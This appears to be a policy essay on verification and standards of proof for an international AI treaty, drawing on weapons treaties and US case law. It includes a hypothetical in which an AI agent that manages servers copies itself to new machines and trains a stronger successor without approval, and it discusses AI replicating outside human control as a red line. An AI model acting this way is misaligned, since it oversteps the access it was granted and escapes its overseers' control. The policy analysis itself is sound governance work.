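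On 23 November the OPCW's director-general said that some states had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX and called on governments with relevant information to share it, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). A clarification request is the mildest step in Article IX and gives the accused state ten days to answer. So states do use the mildest step, even when they are reluctant to take stronger ones.

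### Do the filters deter abuse or accusation?

In nearly 30 years, nobody has made any request for a challenge inspection, frivolous or serious. The lack of frivolous requests therefore doesn't show that the filters separate them from serious ones.

The chemical weapons case doesn't fit well with the objection that filters have frightened off honest accusers, because its filter is so weak. Greengarden lists 12 Council members that would probably have supported a request against Syria in 2018, one more than necessary to prevent a block. The possible penalty was having to pay for an inspection, yet the United States and its allies fired more than 100 missiles at Syria instead of requesting one. They were more likely discouraged by the risk to their intelligence, the prospect of a clean result, or a belief that an inspection would achieve too little. A voting rule even more favourable to accusers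 would not have changed any of these.

The filter for biological weapons complaints is strong, and in 2022 it stopped a Russian request for an investigation, which most governments considered weak. Russia had already taken its accusations to a meeting of the convention's members that September. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* reports that the meeting reached no consensus, though a large majority of participating states rejected the accusations. At the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022).

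Several governments said they were protecting the procedure itself. Britain's ambassador said it voted no to keep "unfounded accusations" from undermining the convention (Woodward, *Russia’s allegations have no credible basis in fact*). Norway abstained, saying that a bad precedent could damage future requests made in good faith (Heimerback, 2022, *SC*).

But the filter didn't deter Russia from making the accusation. Russia got months of publicity and a Security Council debate, and it faced no penalty when it lost. The filter can also block a true charge against a permanent member as easily as a false one. The United States, one of the accused, voted no, as did Britain and France. Any of the three could have vetoed the investigation even if the other 12 members had supported it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes, but only two members voted in favour, so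 nobody had to settle whether that rule applied.

There is little evidence that filters alone deter honest accusers, and not much more that they deter dishonest ones. Filters can usefully stop an official investigation of a baseless charge, but they do harm when they stop the investigation of a valid one.

### Inspections without an accuser

One response to bad-faith accusations is to stop relying on accusers, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose for a future AI treaty in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026). Drawing on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, they argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, so verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse".

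In their design, a global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and could also respond to anomalies and requests from states. The new element is that a sufficiently unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, even if every government preferred not to investigate.

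Triggering inspections automatically could greatly improve deterrence. In the earlier example, a state gained 5 from an undetected breach and lost 10 if inspectors caught it. If its patron can block any inspection, cheating leaves the state better off by 5. Suppose instead that an automatic trigger detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and that an innocent state loses 1 from each inspection. If the inspectors then confirm every real breach, complying is better than cheating by about 8.5.

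The patron can still allow the inspection but block the penalty, in which case inspectors can only take away the gain from cheating. The state is then about half a unit better off if it cheats, even though the trigger still catches nine in ten breaches. Russia, Syria's patron, did something similar when it vetoed an extension of the mandate of the joint UN–OPCW investigators. In Greengarden's view, it most likely did so because they had found Syria responsible for chemical attacks. An automatic trigger would therefore work best with at least one automatic consequence, such as suspending chip deliveries once inspectors confirm a forbidden run.

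The trigger takes human motives out of the decision to inspect, but without human judgement it passes on every false alarm. At the 1,000 data centres in the earlier example, that means 49 wasted inspections for 18 useful ones, which is worthwhile if inspections are cheap. Monthly checks would send inspectors to innocent sites about 590 times a year. The OPCW's routine inspections averaged about 320 a year, so the AI body would need nearly twice that capacity for the false alarms alone.

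If the inspection body didn't have enough inspectors, somebody would have to choose which alarms to ignore, and the political pressure would return. Drawing lots to decide which alarms to investigate would avoid this. A violator could also run lawful but odd-looking jobs at many sites to keep the inspectors busy elsewhere. Requiring two independent signals before an inspection would reduce both problems, but more breaches would be missed.

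Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work, but governments could still act in bad faith at that stage. They would negotiate the settings, and each would prefer a trigger that its rivals' computers set off more often than its own. Governments would also supply much of the data. A government that controls the chip export records could omit deliveries to its own laboratories, and "voluntary" data will be least informative about the operators with the most to hide.

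The treaty would still need a way for states to accuse each other, since an automatic trigger can't respond to a data centre that the network doesn't monitor. For a secret site, the evidence is more likely to be a satellite image or an engineer's account.

Automation should also stop at the inspection. Taking away the accuser's motive doesn't make a single flag strong enough for a breach finding.

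### Evidence, panels and charges

When states do make accusations, the treaty can require them to show their evidence. An inspection request under the test-ban treaty must rest on data from the international monitoring network, on technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or on both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national sources because only a few countries have good ones and might use them selectively, but the United States insisted on including them. An AI treaty should probably accept more kinds of evidence, because a whistleblower may be the only source of information about what a cluster was used to train.

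Requiring accusers to share evidence with every member would deter honest accusers who have sources to protect. An accuser could instead show the evidence in confidence to an independent technical panel. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets the Council ask for a group of experts to examine a disputed case and write a factual report, but only after the accuser has found the first clarification inadequate.

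A panel could restore much of the credibility that accusations lose when some accusers are dishonest. With one accuser in five acting in bad faith, an accusation raised the probability of a breach only to about 7%. Suppose a panel accepts 95% of accusations backed by a genuine monitoring flag and 10% of those backed by nothing, and that dishonest accusers submit a genuine flag when one exists. An accepted accusation then implies about a 21% chance of a breach, not far below the 27% implied by the flag alone. The panel would only have to decide whether the data were real and showed what the accuser said, not whether the accuser was sincere.

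Finding independent experts could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many panel members would have worked for the accused company or its competitors, or would hope to work for them. The treaty could exclude people with recent ties to either side, but there are so few leading laboratories that this might exclude most of the people who understand the evidence.

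Charging the accuser whenever inspectors find nothing is less promising. Suppose the charge is 10 units, and an honest accuser would gain 20 from exposing a real breach. If the chance of a breach is 27%, the accuser's expected gain is 5.4 and its expected charge is 7.3, so it stays silent, even though the inspection would benefit everyone else. An accuser that wants a pretext might value the inspection at 30 whatever the inspectors find, so it requests one despite the charge. A charge for fabricating or concealing evidence is better targeted, and a panel that has seen the evidence could recommend one.

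### A powerful state acting alone

These procedures don't bind a government that can act without them. On 12 April 2018 the OPCW sent a team to investigate a chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Two days later, before the team had entered Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. They fired 76 missiles at one, the Barzah research centre, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 without reporting any violation.

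Those visits were weak evidence of innocence, because Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first one and the inspectors didn't see every area. The three governments may have had much better intelligence. But they could have requested a challenge inspection, and they probably had the votes to keep it from being blocked. They chose not to ask, and no voting rule, panel or penalty could have forced them to.

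A powerful state can also leave the treaty. The test-ban treaty would let a member withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The member would have to describe the events, but nobody would vote on whether they had happened. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a government could cite a rival's supposed breach and withdraw without submitting any evidence to inspectors.

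A good procedure can make a state's decision to avoid it stronger evidence of bad faith. Suppose one accuser in five wants a pretext, and 90% of those would bypass the treaty body. If 80% of honest accusers would also bypass it, because they fear for their intelligence sources, then the chance that an accuser who bypasses it wants a pretext is about 22%, barely above the original 20%. If a trusted, confidential panel persuaded 80% of honest accusers to use the procedure, that chance would be about 53%. Allies could use that difference when deciding whether to join an embargo.

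## Setting different thresholds for different red lines

However a case reaches the treaty body, the body needs thresholds to apply to it. It could set them case by case, weighing how much harm the alleged breach would do and how much a mistaken finding would harm the operator. Alternatively, the drafters could sort the red lines into classes and fix the thresholds for each class before anyone makes an accusation. An accuser then couldn't lower the threshold by describing a more frightening outcome, and operators would know in advance how much evidence it takes to stop their work.

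### Three tiers of proof in American law

American courts already use fixed classes. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the claimant needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A middle tier requires "clear and convincing" evidence. Chief Justice Burger explained the reason for this tier in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Addington v. Texas* (1979).

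Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness, and his mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, while Addington wanted the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, the standard between the two.

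Burger reasoned that a preponderance splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides, which is fair when both stand to lose money. But someone wrongly confined loses much more than the state does if it wrongly lets him go, so he shouldn't bear an equal share of the risk. American courts had used the middle tier for similar reasons in deportation cases and, in some states, in fraud cases, where a mistaken verdict can ruin a reputation.

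He had three main reasons for not going further. Doctors and relatives keep watching a patient after commitment, so they can correct a mistake. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated is bad for that person too. And psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is dangerous. An AI tribunal would face this last problem when deciding whether a system was likely to escape control, but much less when deciding whether a training run took place.

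New York permanently ended a couple's rights to three of their children on a preponderance of the evidence. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court held five to four that this standard was too low and required at least the middle tier, clear and convincing evidence, partly because the loss was permanent. The Court also said that courts must set a standard of proof "in advance", since both sides need to know how the law divides the risk of error between them. It held that good procedures could not make up for a low standard, because lawyers and hearings give a judge information but don't determine how sure the judge must be. By the same reasoning, appointing an expert panel to judge AI breaches doesn't remove the need to set a threshold.

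These cases support setting thresholds by class, but the American classes mostly depend on how much an error would harm the accused, rather than on how dangerous the alleged conduct was. Murder and shoplifting both require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), workers claiming overtime pay argued that their employer should have to meet the middle tier, because the law served the public interest and employers control much of the evidence. The justices unanimously disagreed, saying that courts depart from a preponderance when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases such as when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual.

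An American lawyer would therefore ask what a breach finding does to the accused. A preponderance of the evidence might be enough for a finding that leads to a modest fine, while the middle tier would fit better for one that closes a company permanently. A European negotiator might find this scheme odd, because French and German judges have to be convinced of the facts in both civil and criminal cases.

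*Legal Standards by the Numbers* points out that American courts also state their standards in words, and Burger admitted that nobody really knew how jurors understood them. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews research on this. When researchers expressed the three standards as probabilities, claimants won less often as the standard rose, as intended. Purely verbal definitions didn't have this effect. This is a good reason to put numbers in an AI treaty, though probably only a few. Clermont, in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, finds that legal procedure keeps settling on three categories and looks to psychology for the reason.

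### Lower standards for temporary steps

American law also has separate standards for steps that come before a verdict. In the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the distributor wanted an order keeping the contract alive until the trial. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant such an order if:

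P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it.

This is the expected-cost rule, applied only to a temporary measure. A claimant with a 40% chance of winning can get the order if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much irreparable harm as granting it. The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could recover losses if the order turned out to be a mistake. Brooks (2023) argues that such orders are distinctive because the court can reconsider them later, which gives them option value.

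In *Case v. Montana* (2026), a man had told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself, and she then heard a pop and silence. Police entered his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the officers needed "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that somebody inside was badly hurt or about to be. They didn't need probable cause, the usual test in criminal investigations. But officers who enter on this basis may search no further than the emergency and their own safety require.

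An AI treaty could likewise allow inspections when the probability of a breach is low, but limit what inspectors may look for. Inspectors who enter a data centre on a 2% chance of a forbidden run could check for that run, but not search the operator's other work for other breaches.

### Nine thresholds for three red lines

Drafters might set thresholds for three red lines as follows. The first bans AI systems from posing as people without disclosing it, the second bans undeclared training runs above a computing limit, and the third bans AI that replicates outside human control. The accused is a company in each case. All the figures are illustrative, and one unit is the harm that an inspection does to a data centre that complied.

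| Red line | Severity (harm if nobody intervenes) | Share of that harm nobody can undo | Time left to act | Cost of a false finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisclosed impersonation | 40 | 20% | Months | 10 |
| Undeclared training run | 400 | 50% | Weeks | 200 |
| Replication outside human control | 10,000 | 90% | Days | 600 |

The harm that early action might avert is the severity multiplied by the irreversible share, which comes to 8 units for impersonation, 200 for the training run and 9,000 for replication. How much of that harm each step averts depends on the time left. Suppose an inspection averts 50% of it for impersonation, 25% for the training run and 5% for replication, and a pause averts a further 25%, 30% and 10%. The inspection figure for replication is low because copies of the system may have left the site before the inspectors arrive.

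A public finding comes after these steps. Its benefit is the penalty and the warning to others, worth 10, 100 and 200 units. As before, each threshold is the step's added cost divided by its added cost plus its added benefit:

| Red line | Inspection (cost, benefit) | Temporary pause (cost, benefit) | Public finding (cost, benefit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisclosed impersonation | 20% (1, 4) | 67% (4, 2) | 50% (10, 10) |
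| Undeclared training run | 2% (1, 50) | 25% (20, 60) | 67% (200, 100) |
| Replication outside human control | 1% (5, 450) | 5% (50, 900) | 75% (600, 200) |

The thresholds for the training run are the same as in the earlier response ladder, so a 27% chance of a breach justifies an inspection and a pause. For suspected impersonation, a 27% chance would justify only an inspection. For suspected replication, even a 6% chance would justify a pause. A 27% chance is not enough for a finding in any of the three cases.

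The impersonation row is odd because its threshold for a pause is higher than its threshold for a finding. Shutting down a chatbot service inconveniences all its customers and prevents little permanent harm, since the company can refund people and correct the record. A regulator would do better to let the service run during the investigation, then fine the company if a breach is more likely than not.

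A 1% threshold for inspecting suspected replication is stricter than it looks if such breaches are rare. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flag from the data-centre monitor would justify an inspection but not a pause. A pause would need evidence about three times as strong as the flag.

To see what irreversibility does on its own, we can vary it for the training run and leave everything else alone. The last column assumes that the operator ignores the pause and that only the sanctions following a finding can do the pause's job:

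| Share of the harm nobody can undo | Inspection | Pause | Finding | Finding, if the operator ignores the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 63% | 67% | 64% |
| 50% | 2% | 25% | 67% | 56% |
| 100% | 1% | 14% | 67% | 48% |

As the harm becomes harder to undo, the thresholds for inspecting and pausing fall a long way. The threshold for a finding stays the same if the pause works, and falls much less steeply than the other two if the pause fails. A failed pause has a larger effect for replication, where it would lower the threshold for a finding from 75% to 35%. Drafters who want to keep findings reliable therefore have a strong reason to make pauses enforceable.

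A high threshold for a finding also makes sense for replication because the body can warn people without saying who is responsible. If copies of an AI system are spreading between computers, everyone who runs a vulnerable server needs to know immediately, but the body can take longer to decide which developer, if any, let the system out.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

Arms control offers some evidence on whether states match their treaties to the danger. *Trust but Quantify*, an analysis by Miars, Riley and colleagues for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The analysis grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and is the source of the scores for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention cited earlier. It gave most weight to the number of verification mechanisms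 and how much access inspectors get, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. The inspectors' independence and provisions for national monitoring, such as satellites, counted for less.

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher for verification on average than treaties on low-risk ones. So states tend to verify more where the danger is greater, but there are large exceptions. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 58.69, about 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention. The Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, scored only 13.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons.

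Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand strict verification from the other, whereas multilateral treaties tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. This explains the Soviet-era treaties well but is less convincing for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 48.82 even though only Iran had to open its nuclear sites.

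In September 2026, AMC Insights published a more discouraging companion analysis of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. It finds that 40% of the weapons these agreements regulate have no oversight.

These results mainly concern inspections. None of the six variables measures how sure anyone must be before declaring a violation, so the analysis doesn't support a lower threshold for findings about dangerous weapons. For AI, Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties and automatic triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. If they are right, governments may accept a 2% threshold for a visit more easily than letting inspectors read any code.

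### Accusers who relabel the charge

Once the classes have different thresholds, an accuser whose evidence is too weak for one class will allege a breach in another with a lower threshold. Suppose the evidence gives a 15% chance of an undeclared training run. That is below the 25% needed for a pause, so the accuser says instead that the operator is building an AI that will replicate outside human control, a charge for which 5% is enough.

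The Supreme Court foresaw this kind of move in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. They searched a 15-year-old who fitted the description and found one. Florida argued that guns are so dangerous that police should be able to act on tips too unreliable to justify other searches. The justices rejected this exception because it would let anybody have an enemy searched by making a false call. They also expected it to spread to tips about drugs, since some lower courts had held that people carrying large amounts of drugs can be expected to carry guns.

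But they left open whether a report of a bomb would be different. That leaves some room for a very low threshold for the most dangerous charges, as long as accusers can't easily move other charges into that class.

The best protection is to apply each threshold to the probability of the whole charge. If there is a 15% chance of a hidden run, and one hidden run in 20 would produce a system that escapes, the chance of replication is 0.75%, which is too low even for an inspection under the replication class. To justify a pause, the accuser would need evidence that such a run, if it exists, has at least about a one in three chance of ending in an escape, and a frightening description of what replication would do is not evidence of that.

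An accuser who wants a public finding has the opposite incentive, to allege an undeclared run rather than replication, because a finding needs only 67% certainty for an undeclared run but 75% for replication. This is mostly harmless. An operator that did carry out an undeclared run has no reason to complain about that finding, provided it receives the penalty for an undeclared run.

Accusers can relabel the response as well as the charge. A government that lacks the evidence for sanctions might ask for a "temporary" pause and renew it every week. In *Santosky*, the justices noted that a state doesn't settle how much proof a proceeding needs by calling it civil, and they looked at what the proceeding did to the people involved. A treaty could apply the same reasoning by capping the total length of a pause. After that, the body would have to meet the threshold for sanctions or let the operator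 restart.

### Disputes over which class applies

Sometimes both sides will agree on the facts but sincerely disagree about which class the case belongs to. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, proposes a red line on replication. It would forbid an AI system to copy or improve itself, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

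An AI agent with permission to manage a company's servers could copy itself to a new server to finish a job sooner, then use spare chips to train a better version of itself. The company might argue that its general permission counted as approval, so the worst charge is an undeclared training run. The accuser might argue that the charge is replication because nobody approved the copy.

IDAIS wanted methods for applying its red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. Similarly, drafters can settle many of these disputes before they arise. They can publish worked examples that state which class each case belongs to, and let developers ask for a ruling before starting an unusual project. They also need to decide in advance whether governments belong in a separate class from companies, since a false finding against a nuclear-armed state could do far more harm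 than one against a company. If the body decided this after an accusation, it could demand less evidence against states it disliked.

The treaty needs a default for the cases that remain. An unnecessary inspection does little harm, so the lower of the two thresholds makes sense for inspections. The higher one makes sense for a finding, which can wait for a ruling on the class. The choice is harder for a pause. Suppose the probability of a breach is 10%, which is enough for a pause under the replication class but not under the training-run class. Pausing then has an expected net benefit of 45 units if replication is the right class, and an expected net loss of 12 units if the training run is. The body should therefore pause if there is more than about a one in five chance that the replication class is right.

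That rule would reward accusers for making a doubtful case that the worse class applies. A reasonable compromise is a pause of a day or two while a panel decides only which class applies.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that New START had to deal with hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention with advances in synthetic biology. It argues that AI agreements may need to adapt quickly.

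Suppose better algorithms cut the time left to stop a forbidden training run from weeks to days. An inspection might then avert only 5% of the irreversible harm instead of 25%, and its threshold would rise from 2% to 9%. With inspections achieving so little, a pause might avert half of the harm, and its threshold would fall from 25% to 17%. Under the drafters' original thresholds, inspections would now begin on too little evidence and pauses would require too much.

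The obvious remedy is a scheduled review, perhaps every six months. IDAIS likewise described its list of red lines as incomplete and planned to add to it at later meetings. But a government that expects to be accused will use the review to push for higher thresholds, and one preparing an accusation will push for lower ones. The treaty could limit this by applying new thresholds only to cases opened after the review.

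The parties may also fail to agree on new figures. If the old ones stay in force, any state that benefits from them has a reason to block a change. If the old ones lapse, any state that dislikes having thresholds can get rid of them by refusing to agree. The treaty could avoid both problems by fixing a range, such as 1% to 10% for inspecting a suspected training run, and letting a technical panel choose the figure within it.

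Reviews would also let the body check its probability estimates against what inspectors found. Suppose it had ordered 200 inspections, estimating the chance of a breach at 2% or more in each case, and none had found a breach. If the estimates were right, the cases were independent and the inspectors missed nothing, the chance of this result would be less than 2%. The body should then suspect that it overestimates how often operators cheat, and correct its base rate before changing any threshold.
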